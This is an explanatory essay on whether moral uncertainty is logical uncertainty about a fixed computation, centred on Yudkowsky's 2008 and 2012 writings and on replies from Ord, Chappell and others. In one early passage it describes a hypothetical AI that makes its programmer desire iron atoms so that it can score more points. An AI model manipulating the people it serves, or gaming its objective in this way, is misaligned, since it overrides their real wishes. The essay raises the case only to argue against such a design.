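# Moral uncertainty as logical uncertainty about the output of one's own values

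## Facts, theorems and moral questions: three kinds of not knowing

A person is morally uncertain when they know the relevant facts about the world but still don't know what is right or valuable. Jansenist and Jesuit theologians argued about moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it became a sustained topic in modern philosophy after Ted Lockhart's 2000 book on it. Most of that work is about how people should act while they are uncertain. A separate question is what kind of ignorance moral uncertainty is. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed that moral words refer to a fixed computation that people carry without being able to see its results directly. If he is right, wondering whether an act is wrong is like wondering whether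 a large number is prime.

A person might not know whether it rained in Bergen yesterday, or whether 8,051 is a prime number, divisible only by 1 and itself. A person who knows all the facts about octopuses, including what they feel and how they die in the fishery, might still not know whether it is wrong to eat them.

A person might be equally unsure about a fact, a theorem and a moral question. Philosophers express this uncertainty with a credence, a degree of confidence in a claim written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The number is usually an idealization. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) assign credences to whole moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty*, and they add that their argument does not depend on the exact values. Someone could have a credence of 0.5 that it rained in Bergen, 0.5 that 8,051 is prime and 0.5 that eating octopus is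 wrong. This person would have to do quite different things to improve each credence.

### Rain

Not knowing about the rain is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. Observation would help, such as looking at the weather station's record or asking someone who was there, but thinking harder about the concept of rain would not.

Empirical uncertainty can have moral consequences without being moral uncertainty. In a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford entry on decision-making, a physician named Jill must treat a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She has no doubt that a cure is good and a death is terrible, so her uncertainty is only empirical.

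### The number 8,051

Looking at the world can settle the second question only if a person or a calculator has done the arithmetic. This is logical uncertainty: not knowing what follows from what one already has, when only further thought or computation would help.

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school mathematics contest around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a pocket calculator. One method is trial division, which means dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn until one goes in exactly. The search can stop at the square root of 8,051, just under 90, because two factors larger than that would multiply to more than 8,051. The first twenty-two primes fail, but the twenty-third, 83, goes in 97 times, so 8,051 is not prime. Pomerance suspected there was a cleverer method, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and began dividing too late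 to solve the problem. The cleverer method was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Trial division is a computation: an abstract procedure that gives an answer, called the output, for each input. The computation is distinct from any brain or machine that carries it out, so a schoolboy with a pencil can run the same computation as a modern processor. Someone can know every step of trial division, and know that the input is 8,051, without knowing the output. In a paper in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein similarly describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs.

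Suppose a sealed device shows a green or red light for each number typed into it, and nobody has said what rule it follows. Uncertainty about which light will come on for 8,051 is then at least partly empirical, because one would have to open the device or watch it work to learn the rule. A person who knows trial division, by contrast, already has the full procedure and only has to carry it out.

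That shortage can last a long time. The number 2²⁵¹ − 1 takes only a few symbols to write down. According to a 1984 speech quoted by Pomerance, the French mathematician Mersenne guessed about three hundred years earlier that it was composite (not prime). A proof followed some two centuries later, but the factors were found only in 1984, after 32 hours on a Cray computer. For about a hundred years, then, people knew that the number had smaller factors but did not know all of them. People can learn logical facts in stages, even when a definition has fixed all of them from the start.

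Logical uncertainty also seems to come in degrees. Suppose a contestant has noticed that 8,051 is not divisible by 2 or 5, because it ends in 1, or by 3, because its digits add up to 14. Roughly one in nine whole numbers of about this size is prime, but among those that pass these three tests the proportion is roughly two in five. A credence of about 0.4 that 8,051 is prime therefore looks sensible for someone who has checked only this much, even though the claim is false and chance plays no part in it. Similarly, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* recommends that a reasoner with no information about a very remote digit of pi put roughly 10% on its being a 7. Such credences are natural enough, but they fit poorly with ordinary probability theory, which, as Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out, typically assumes a reasoner with perfect knowledge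 of logic.

### The octopus

Moral uncertainty is not knowing what is right or valuable even when the relevant empirical facts are known. MacAskill and his co-authors introduce it with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows everything relevant about what the money could do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In their second example, a government knows exactly how much a carbon tax would cost people now and help people later, but does not know how to weigh one group against the other.

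Ordinary people seem to distinguish between empirical and normative questions. In a doctoral dissertation on the psychology of moral uncertainty, Theisen found that the uncertainty people experience over complex moral cases has two dimensions, which correspond closely to this distinction.

In practice, factual and moral uncertainty come mixed. Much of the argument about eating octopus is empirical: whether the animals feel pain, how much, how quickly they die, and what the diner would have eaten instead. The octopus question as posed here takes all of that as known. The remaining questions are how much an animal's pain counts against a person's enjoyment of a meal, and whether a painless death would wrong a solitary creature that lives only a year or two anyway. It is hard to say what further observation of octopuses would settle them.

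Some moral ignorance is plainly logical. A person may accept a moral rule and know the facts it applies to, but not have worked out what it implies. Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, roughly, an action is permissible only if one could will, without contradiction, that everyone act the same way. This test forbids getting out of trouble by making a promise one knows one cannot keep, because if everybody in trouble made such promises, nobody would believe them, and they would no longer get anyone out of trouble. Reaching that conclusion takes several steps of reasoning, and a person could know the test by heart without having taken them. Alice's predicament looks different, because she has no agreed rule to apply. The claim at issue is that her ignorance is also logical, and that she already has whatever fixes the answer.

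### Necessary and a priori

The distinction between necessary and contingent claims explains why someone would look to mathematics for a comparison. A claim is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it is true but might not have been. The rain in Bergen was contingent, whereas it is necessary that 83 × 97 = 8,051. *Logical Uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, says that we can easily imagine a coin that came up heads coming up tails instead, but that it is hard to imagine a world in which the mathematical facts are different.

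The other term concerns how we know a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a person has a priori justification for a claim when their reasons for believing it come from merely understanding it or thinking about it. Empirical (or a posteriori) justification needs something more, such as observation through the senses. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is a candidate for a priori justification, but "Two quarts of any liquid added to two more make four quarts" has to be tested by experiment. It is false, because water and carbon tetrachloride do not combine that way. The entry also lists "It is wrong to punish the innocent" as an a priori candidate, and pairs it with the empirical claim that people who are unjustly punished often become angry and resentful.

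Most philosophers think it is a mistake to equate necessary truths with truths that can be known without observation. On a widely held view, it is a necessary truth that water is H₂O, but chemists had to discover it. The philosopher Saul Kripke offered an example of the reverse. Suppose we fix the meaning of "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. Then we know without measuring that the stick is a metre long at that moment, even though it could have been longer or shorter.

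Fundamental moral claims are usually thought to be both necessary and a priori. Bhogal illustrates the case for necessity with an example in *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*. Margot punches Kosta, which is wrong. The punch might have been acceptable in other circumstances, such as a professional wrestling match. But imagining the match changes only the descriptive facts, and we apply the same moral principles to both cases. So particular verdicts can vary across possible situations while the underlying principles stay the same. Rosen (2020), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, finds the same division in the work of T. M. Scanlon, who explains particular facts about what we have reason to do by combining contingent non-normative facts with pure normative principles.

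In the octopus question, the candidate for a necessary truth is a conditional: if an animal has certain capacities, and dies in a certain way for a certain kind of meal, then eating it is wrong. "It is wrong to eat octopus" is not a good candidate, since octopuses could have lacked any capacity to feel. Supposing that the facts are known lets us consider the conditional by itself.

Kant supported the a priori part by arguing that we cannot learn how people should act from how they do act. Observing how things go also seems not to be enough to show how they must go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* describes the familiar view that we know the basic moral principle or principles by thought alone and reach everyday verdicts by adding empirical facts. In 1930, W. D. Ross compared the principles with mathematical axioms and held that believing them involves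 "the same trust in our reason that is involved in our confidence in mathematics".

But Ross did not think ethics worked entirely like arithmetic. His principles only identify features of an act, such as keeping a promise or harming someone, that count for or against it. He thought that no general rule decides which feature should prevail when they conflict, and that even someone who knew every principle and every non-moral fact could not deduce the verdict mechanically. So a philosopher can accept the comparison with axioms and still deny that a mechanical procedure like trial division could settle a moral question about octopuses.

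The necessity of moral principles is also disputed. Bhogal finds it puzzling that philosophers take moral principles to be necessary but the laws of nature to be contingent, when the two look so similar in structure, and he says he is very unsure whether to accept both claims. *What is normative necessity* defends a more modest notion, on which a principle is normatively necessary if it would have held whatever the non-normative facts had been. This may be enough for the comparison with mathematics, because it also implies that the conditional would hold even if the facts about octopuses were different.

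A priori questions can also be hard, and their answers uncertain. Pomerance's contest problem was a priori, and he did not solve it. The Stanford entry on a priori justification describes a person who might reasonably start out believing that it is always wrong to punish an innocent person, and then think of a case in which doing so would stop some evil men from punishing him and many others. It adds that someone who has carefully worked through a mathematical proof can lose their justification for believing the result if an expert tells them the proof is probably mistaken.

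### What a moral claim might be about

So far the discussion has taken for granted that the octopus question has a true answer. Whether it does, and what would make the answer true, is the business of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, they describe. The main positions, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sets out at more length, are these:

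- Naturalist moral realism: there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them, and they belong to the world that the sciences describe, as they would if wrongness were a matter of how much happiness an act destroys.
- Non-naturalist moral realism: there are such facts, but they do not fit within the scientific picture of the world.
- Subjectivism: a person who calls eating octopus wrong is reporting their own attitude, roughly "I disapprove of eating octopus".
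- Expressivism: a person who calls it wrong is voicing disapproval, much as one might by tone of voice, and is not reporting anything.
- Error theory: moral claims do try to state facts, but nothing in the world has the property of being wrong, so the claim that eating octopus is wrong is untrue.

The choice among these views affects whether the octopus question seems more like the question about the rain, more like the question about 8,051, or like neither. Swinburne (2015) argues in *Necessary Moral Principles* that moral realism implies necessary principles that we can discover a priori, which would put the octopus question close to the question about 8,051. A simple subjectivist has reason to treat it more like the question about the rain, since what a person disapproves of is a contingent fact about that person, discovered by introspection or by watching what they do. An error theorist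 thinks there is no wrongness to discover in either way. Even a realist who likes the mathematical comparison has to admit a large difference. Everyone who understands "prime" agrees on what would settle whether 8,051 is prime, but nobody has produced a test for wrongness with that sort of agreement behind it.

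## The claim that morality is a fixed computation with an unknown output

Yudkowsky proposed that people already have a test for wrongness, although nobody can write it down. He set out this idea in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008, and the central one is *The Meaning of Right*. He wanted to build an AI system that would do what is right, so he needed to know what "right" refers to.

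### Two calculators

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that a system told to do whatever its programmer wants could change what the programmer wants. Suppose the programmer mildly wants something that is hard to obtain, and the system scores 20 points for supplying 20 units of it. The system could instead make the programmer intensely desire iron atoms, supply 30 units of iron, and score 60. The programmer would then have what they want, but hardly anyone would choose this outcome beforehand.

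Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake in this design with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and the second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" If a faulty part makes the first calculator show 6, its answer is wrong. The second calculator is right whatever number it shows, because that number is its output.

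Yudkowsky thinks that people making moral decisions are like a calculator that computes 2 + 3, rather than one that computes what its own output will be. Someone deciding whether to lie to a friend thinks about things like whether the friend will get hurt, and doesn't try to predict their own decision. If the question were "What will I decide?", any decision would be right and nobody could make a moral mistake.

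He adds that the first calculator cannot print out its own question, even though the question is built into its transistors and the calculator computes the answer whenever someone presses the keys. Yudkowsky thinks people are in the same position, and that their question is extremely complicated and has no simple approximation.

He illustrates this with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). An imaginary species cares above all about making pebble heaps of the correct size. Its members agree that 23 and 29 are correct but cannot say why. A great leader once declared 91 correct, but after some centuries the species changed its mind and scattered those heaps. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers, and that 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957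 is 19 × 103. The philosopher's argument worked even though nobody in the story could state the rule behind it.

The parable favours Yudkowsky's view because he gave his species a rule with a definite answer for every heap. The dispute is over whether people have anything like such a rule.

### "Right" as a one-place function

A function is a rule that takes inputs to outputs. Yudkowsky distinguishes one-place functions, which take one input, from two-place functions, which take two. We could treat "sexy" as a two-place function whose inputs are an admirer and the person admired, so that the answer varies with the admirer. Or we could hold one particular sense of what is sexy fixed, which leaves only the person admired as an input.

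The same choice arises for "right". A two-place function R(p, a) would look up how person p currently chooses between actions and apply that method to act a. A one-place function R(a) would apply the same fixed criteria to the act, whoever was asking. Yudkowsky says he uses "right" to mean a one-place function. Its output depends on whether the child lived, whether anyone else was killed, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was served, and many other things.

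Yudkowsky tests this by imagining a pill that makes a person want to kill people. On the two-place reading, the pill would make killing right for whoever took it, because it changes the first input. On the one-place reading, there is no such input to change, so killing would still be wrong. The person might well kill, but he says something other than morality would then be controlling their actions. This matches how most people talk about such cases, since they wouldn't say that taking the pill makes murder acceptable.

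The pill example is limited because a person who took the pill might start using the word "right" for a different function, and killing might be "right" by that function. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips does not disagree with us about what is right, because it is not computing rightness.

Yudkowsky thinks rightness can be a real property even though no physical object contains it. He asks us to imagine a mind that automatically perceives the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by 5. Its owner cannot count, and only notices that 17 objects look the same in this respect as 2 objects. The remainder is not a physical ingredient of the group like electric charge, but it is still true that 17 objects have a remainder of 2 and false that they have a remainder of 3. He thinks rightness is derived in the same way, but by a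 far longer computation.

### The arguments that would sway us

If the computation contained only what a person values today, people could never learn that their values were mistaken. Yudkowsky therefore includes the moral arguments that would sway a person who heard them. He regards his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". If the extrapolation is not coherent, the computation may have no single output.

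The computation is fixed in the sense that its starting point is fixed. Moral arguments can change what a person values for its own sake, and even what they accept as a moral argument, but these changes all follow from the person's starting point. Similarly, a program can rewrite parts of itself while it runs, but its initial code and inputs still determine the result.

Only some changes of mind count as moral progress. Yudkowsky says that learning a new fact is a legitimate influence on one's values, unlike being drugged, and adds that this is itself a moral judgment. The computation therefore has to contain some standard for which influences to allow. He warns against defining the idealized result as whatever the idealized result would approve of, since such a definition might never give an answer or might allow any answer, which is the same defect the second calculator has.

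### Ord's reading and the philosophical ancestors

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, proposed a short summary of the view: "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected it and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why. Ord's summary is about what the speaker would do, so Yudkowsky thinks it resembles the second calculator's question. In his own version, "I should do X" means that X answers the question of what will save people, let them have more fun, give them more control over their lives, and so on.

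Someone who takes the pill and then learns every relevant fact might still attempt to kill people, and by Ord's formula killing would then be what they should do. But one could repair the formula by tying it to the speaker as they actually are now, before any pill. "I should do X" would then mean that I, as I actually am now, would attempt X if I were fully informed.

With this repair the two views nearly agree, as another of Ord's examples shows. Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and no further arguments would then change her mind. Ord asked whether the question behind Mary's "should" is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that the question starts out with her present view and her responsiveness to arguments, and that "should" refers to where these lead, which may well be the sum of everyone's pleasure.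 Ord's original summary gives the same result.

The remaining difference between Ord's formula and Yudkowsky's view is mostly about explanation. On Ord's formula, an act is right because Mary would attempt it if she were informed, whereas on Yudkowsky's view, an informed Mary would attempt it because it is the answer to the question she was already asking. Similarly, a reliable calculator shows 5 for 2 + 3 because 5 is the sum.

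Philosophers had already proposed views of this kind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an undated page on an online reference site, lists the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest antecedents, along with Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. An ideal-advisor theory, roughly, explains what is good for a person by what a better-informed and more rational version of that person would want for them. Ord's summary has this form. Moral functionalism explains a moral word by its role in a network of moral opinions, including how they bear on one another and on action. That is closer to Yudkowsky's "big computation", which also has many parts and no short definition. Yudkowsky's distinctive contribution is to treat the result as the unknown output of a computation. Arbital describes this output as a logical constant, fixed for a given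 person at a given moment, which the person is uncertain about because they cannot run the process that would reveal it.

### What morality shares with 19 × 103

Many readers did not see why Yudkowsky kept calling morality a computation, so he explained it again using multiplication. Suppose you count 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle of pebbles and 103 along the other. You don't immediately know how many there are in total, but you can go home and work out that there are 1,957 without looking at the pebbles again. He thinks moral discovery can be similar. Someone sees a slave being whipped and does not immediately think that slavery is wrong, but goes home, imagines being the slave, and concludes that it is.

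We can predict that two working calculators will agree on 19 × 103 before we see either answer, because they carry out the same computation. People who think separately about a moral question sometimes agree too, and Yudkowsky suggests they do so more often than chance would explain.

The third similarity is the possibility of error. If a cosmic ray hits a transistor and a calculator shows 1,959, the answer is wrong only relative to the multiplication we meant the calculator to carry out, since the calculator still obeys the laws of physics. A person's brain could likewise produce a moral judgment that differs from the output of their own moral computation. Agreement among many fallible calculators can also be evidence about the right answer.

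Yudkowsky says that these similarities do not prove that morality is a kind of multiplication. The evidence from agreement is also fairly weak, because people with similar brains and upbringings would tend to share attitudes whether or not those attitudes approximated the output of a computation. One of his readers objected that people who doubt a calculator can lay out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and count them, but to check a moral judgment they seem to have only their own judgment and other people's. Yudkowsky replies to such doubts that moral justification has to start from the moral standards people have, but arithmetic is still much easier to check.

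The comparison can also include facts about the world. Suppose you see a long line of pebbles and want to know how many pebbles six such lines would contain. You have counted eight, with more to go, when someone blindfolds you. You know the answer is even and greater than 48, but to find it you would need to learn how many pebbles are in the line and multiply by six. Similarly, which wire a person should cut to disarm a bomb depends on how the bomb is wired. Yudkowsky treats the state of the world as the input to the moral computation, so the same computation can give the red wire as the answer for one bomb and the green wire for another.

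### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Yudkowsky's account requires that people can be wrong about their own values, and the philosopher Richard Chappell doubted that it allowed this. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's claim is about what his own moral norms prohibit, Sally seems to have nothing to dispute. Yudkowsky replied that Bob does not have direct access to the output of his own morality, which is a compact specification whose outputs have to be worked out. A Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, can also have a short description and an output that has to be worked out. Yudkowsky mentions one with six states and two symbols that he could describe aloud in ten seconds, and that prints about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops.

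He gives several examples of how Bob could be wrong. In one, Bob might make an empirical mistake, believing that fetuses are aware of the outside world when they are not. Correcting this could change Bob's opinion of abortion without changing anything he values for its own sake.

In another example, Bob's error is mainly logical. He might have decided what counts as a person while he was confused about consciousness, and clearer thinking would lead him to a different general rule. Yudkowsky describes such errors as a failure to consider valid arguments that are hard to find. Bob would be like someone who has not yet tried dividing 8,051 by 83. But if his confusion comes from not knowing how brains work, scientific observation might also help him.

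Bob's upbringing could cause a different sort of error. Suppose he was raised as a Christian and no longer thinks that this should influence his moral views, but it still affects how he weighs the considerations for and against abortion without his knowing it. He thinks his conclusion follows from the beliefs he now endorses, but it comes from his upbringing. This is like the cosmic ray hitting the calculator. Bob could discover the error by going through his reasoning again or from psychological evidence about himself, so the error is not purely logical or purely about the world outside him.

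Finally, Bob might believe that God's word determines what is right and that God has prohibited abortion in the Bible. Yudkowsky calls this a metaethical mistake (a mistake about what morality is) that would lead to errors in many particular judgments. It may also involve factual mistakes about God and the Bible. A religious believer would reject this diagnosis, and one has to accept much of Yudkowsky's account to count Bob's belief as a malfunction.

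So only one of these examples, the mistaken rule about personhood, looks much like not knowing a theorem. Moral uncertainty could be logical uncertainty only after we set aside ignorance about fetuses, Bob's psychology and what moral words mean.

### Learning what happened and learning what is right

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he asks why it is right to save a child's life. Someone who asks whether an event turned out well, and learns that the child survived, has learned an empirical fact. Another person might already know the whole situation but need a complicated moral argument to decide whether what happened was right. Yudkowsky says that this person learns a "logical / computational fact", which is the output of the rightness function for that situation. A person who knows everything about octopuses and still wonders whether to eat them would be in this second position.

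He uses an imaginary machine that only saves children to explain how the two kinds of fact combine. The machine starts from situations in which a child lives and traces back through their causes to find actions that lead to them. If jumping in the air would save the child, that is an empirical truth about the world. It is a logical truth that the tracing procedure, applied to such a world, marks jumping as an action that leads to the child living.

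Some moral questions leave very little to compute. Yudkowsky thinks asking why happiness is good is less like asking why 2 + 2 = 4 and more like asking why 4 = 4, because happiness is one of the things the function checks for directly. He also uses this idea to answer the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that, for any definition of "good", we can still ask whether what fits the definition is good.

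### The 2012 restatement

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), starting with fairness. Three people find a pie that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each have a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas about fairness. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. He says that if there are no other relevant differences between them, fairness is the procedure of dividing equally, which gives them a third each. He thinks defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would be circular, like defining numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number.

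In more complicated cases, he says, a dispute about fairness could have three sources. The parties might share the same principles but misapply them. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of three people alive, someone might wrongly infer from a sophisticated principle of equity that they should divide it equally, when the principle calls for a lottery. The parties might have different beliefs about the facts, such as how many pies there are. Or they might be using the word "fair" for different logical functions, in which case they want different things and do not disagree about fairness.

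The essay also argues more directly that morality is logical. Yudkowsky begins with an old argument against basing morality on God's commands: slaughtering babies would not become good if God commanded it. He then observes that no other change to the physical world would make it good either. He concludes that if we can't imagine a world where the moral truth is different, what is right must be a logical matter and not a physical one.

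The argument supports the claim that basic moral principles are necessary, but it does not by itself show that they are the outputs of a computation. On the widely held view described earlier, it is a necessary truth that water is H₂O, but nobody could derive it from logic. Someone who believes in irreducible moral facts can also agree that no rearrangement of the world would make it good to slaughter babies.

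It is also unclear whether this view is a form of moral realism. In 2008 one of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that his position is usually called moral relativism, or more technically anti-realism. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that saying logical facts make moral claims true is not anti-realism, and Arbital also counts the view as realist. Both sides have a point, because the outputs of a fixed function do not depend on anyone's opinion, but which function a person's moral words refer to depends on that person's brain.

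Philosophers have suggested to Yudkowsky that he is treating "fair" as a rigid designator, an expression that names the same thing whichever possible situation we use it to describe. He says he does not see it that way, because he cares about the logical object, not which sound people use for it. But his pill example still requires "right" to keep its present meaning when we talk about the person who has taken the pill.

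### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not lay out a formal argument that moral uncertainty is logical uncertainty, but his account suggests this one:

1. A person's moral words name a fixed computation, which includes the arguments that would sway that person.
2. The person does not know all of the computation's outputs.
3. Given the state of the world, the outputs follow logically from the computation.
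4. Therefore, if a person knows the relevant facts about the world and is still morally uncertain, the remaining uncertainty is logical.

Most metaethical objections depend on rejecting premise 1. Expressivists reject it because they think moral words don't name anything, and error theorists because they think nothing exists for those words to name. Anyone who thinks a person could know every fact and theorem and still be morally mistaken must also reject it. So must anyone who thinks nothing about a person's brain or language determines which computation their moral words name.

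Premise 2 is much harder to deny. A person who denied it would have to think that being right is the same as having their present approval, and that people always know what they approve of and what their approval implies.

Premise 3 fails if the computation gives no answer in some cases. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says "to whatever extent", and he told a reader that hearing arguments in different orders might lead people to different conclusions. If so, there would sometimes be no fact for a person to be uncertain about.

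A program could simulate how Bob responds to arguments, and its output would be a logical fact even if none of the arguments were proofs. So objecting that moral arguments persuade people without proving anything is not enough. The objector has to say that an argument's power to persuade Bob does not make its conclusion right, which is an attack on premise 1. Problems with assigning credences to moral claims, or with acting on them, do not refute any of the premises, because someone unsure whether a large number is prime can face the same problems.

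The premises also don't establish the conclusion. Bob's uncertainty is logical only if he already has his moral computation, and it is not obvious that he does in the relevant sense. Unlike someone who knows trial division, he can't state the steps, so he is more like the owner of the sealed device with the red and green lights. Still, Bob may be able to use the computation without being able to describe it, much as people can tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical without knowing the rules of grammar. If so, thinking harder about abortion could bring him closer to the output. But a psychologist who studied Bob might also discover something about which computation he is using that Bob could not have learned by logic alone.

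## Not knowing which computation moral words name, and not knowing what it outputs

Bob can be uncertain about whether abortion is wrong in two ways. He has reference uncertainty if he doesn't know which computation the word "wrong" names when he uses it, and a psychologist who studied him might be able to tell him. He has output uncertainty if he doesn't know what that computation outputs for abortion, which he might learn by thinking hard about it. Someone faced with the sealed device and its red and green lights could have both kinds of uncertainty. They might not know what rule the device follows, and after learning the rule they might still not have worked out its output for 8,051.

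Only uncertainty about what the computation outputs is plainly logical. Once someone has settled on a computation and supplied the facts about an act, the answer follows, and they can find it only by more thought or computing. Uncertainty about which computation moral words name is harder to classify. It might be empirical, since we can observe brains and habits of speech, or semantic, meaning that it concerns how words get their meanings, or the choice between candidate computations might itself be a moral question.

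### One credence made from four

Suppose Ingrid knows all the facts about octopuses and has narrowed the meaning of "wrong" down to two computations. Computation A counts everything that a feeling creature stands to lose. Computation B asks which rules people could justify to one another, so animals matter only indirectly. Ingrid has a credence of 0.7 that "wrong" names A and 0.3 that it names B. Both computations are hard to carry out. She has a credence of 0.6 that A condemns eating octopus, and 0.2 that B does. Her credence that eating octopus is wrong is the weighted average:

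(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

Now a psychologist tests Ingrid's reactions to several hundred cases and finds that they fit B better than she had thought. She changes her credences about what "wrong" names from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. She has learned nothing about what A or B says about octopuses, but her total falls:

(0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36

Suppose instead that Ingrid never meets the psychologist, but thinks of an argument that A condemns eating octopus. Her credence in that output rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and her total rises too:

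(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

Ingrid cannot tell from the figure of 0.48 alone which kind of inquiry she needs. If she worked through both computations and found that A outputs "wrong" for eating octopus and B outputs "permissible", her credence that it is wrong would be 0.7, and no further computing would change it. Her credence would instead be 0.6 if she became certain that "wrong" names A without thinking further about A, and then only logical reasoning about A's output would help.

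The sum assumes that "wrong" names either A or B. An error theorist would want Ingrid to allow that it might name nothing. If she gave that possibility a credence of 0.1, A 0.6 and B 0.3, her credence that eating octopus is wrong would be 0.42. The sum also uses only yes-or-no verdicts, and comparing how strongly A and B condemn an act is a separate difficulty.

Ingrid's credences about reference and output can also change together, even though A's output about octopuses does not depend on what anyone calls A. Yudkowsky thinks that the arguments that would sway a person help to determine which computation is theirs. If he is right, Ingrid learns something about herself as well as about A when an argument convinces her.

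### What fixes the reference of "right", and what "right" is about

Philosophers who called Yudkowsky's "fair" a rigid designator were comparing it to a name such as "George Washington", which still refers to the same man when we say that he might have died in childhood or had another name. "The first person to climb Everest" is not a rigid designator, because if somebody else had climbed it first, the phrase would refer to that person.

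Yudkowsky did not describe his view as rigid designation because, he argued, someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry has not said anything false. Some of his readers replied that he had misunderstood the term. Rigid designation concerns what one speaker's word refers to when that speaker describes different situations, and other speakers can still use the same word for something else.

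Chappell used the idea to separate two claims in Yudkowsky's account. One is that "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things like love and friendship. The other is that the word has this meaning because the speaker, suitably idealized, desires X, Y and Z. So the speaker's desires determine what "right" refers to, but the word is not about desires.

The metre stick in Paris is similar. The stick fixes which length "one metre" names, but if the stick had been longer, a metre would still have been the length it is now. In the same way, murder would still have been wrong if Chappell had wanted to kill people. In that case he could have truthfully said "Murder is right", but he would have been speaking a slightly different language.

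Yudkowsky said this sounded good to him but asked whether Chappell could explain it without the word "reference". He thought reference is not a basic ingredient of the world and must reduce to something else. Whatever it reduces to is what Ingrid is unsure about when she divides her credence between A and B.

Chappell's distinction shows how an empirical discovery could bear on a necessary truth. Chemists discovered by experiment that "water" names H₂O. If Ingrid's desires determine what "wrong" names, a psychologist could similarly discover that it names B, even though no experiment could change what B outputs. On this view, her 0.7 reflects empirical uncertainty and her 0.6 reflects logical uncertainty. Chappell rejects the view because he thinks an objective metaethics should not let preferences determine what moral words refer to.

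### Which computation does a brain perform?

In 2008, Chappell asked Yudkowsky what determines which idealized computation a person is referring to. Suppose Bob and Sally give different answers to a moral question. They might be using different computations, or they might be using the same computation and one of them has made a mistake. Chappell wanted to know what facts about Bob and Sally would make one description true rather than the other. He suspected that the physical facts do not settle this, because the answer depends on how we abstract and idealize from them.

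One commenter replied that "should" refers to whatever computation the brain performs when a person tries to work out what they should do. He asked how the person could otherwise mean anything by the word. Chappell answered that this still leaves open which computation the brain performs, because we can interpret the same brain as performing many different ones.

Another commenter suggested that if Bob has miscalculated, he will correct his mistake when someone shows it to him, but if he and Sally use different computations, they will remain opposed. Chappell replied that there might be several ways to correct Bob, each leading to a different conclusion that he would then defend against all further argument. He also worried that this test makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong, since any inconsistency that survived argument would count as part of Bob's true morality.

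A third commenter accepted that physical facts never fully determine which computation something performs, but did not think this was a problem for the theory, arguing that engineers build bridges that stand without a perfect model of the universe. This is a good reply if the remaining candidate computations agree about the cases that matter, because then how Ingrid divides her credence among them makes no difference, but it does not help her if they disagree about octopuses.

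Chappell's objection resembles a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in a 1982 book. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125, and a sceptic asks how they know they meant plus in the past. Every sum they have done fits both functions, but if they meant quus, the answer should be 5.

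The person could say they were following a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But the sceptic can ask the same question about what they meant by "count". The person could also point to the answers they are disposed to give, but some numbers are too large for anyone to think about, and people are disposed to make mistakes in long sums. We can call those answers mistakes only if we already know which function the person meant.

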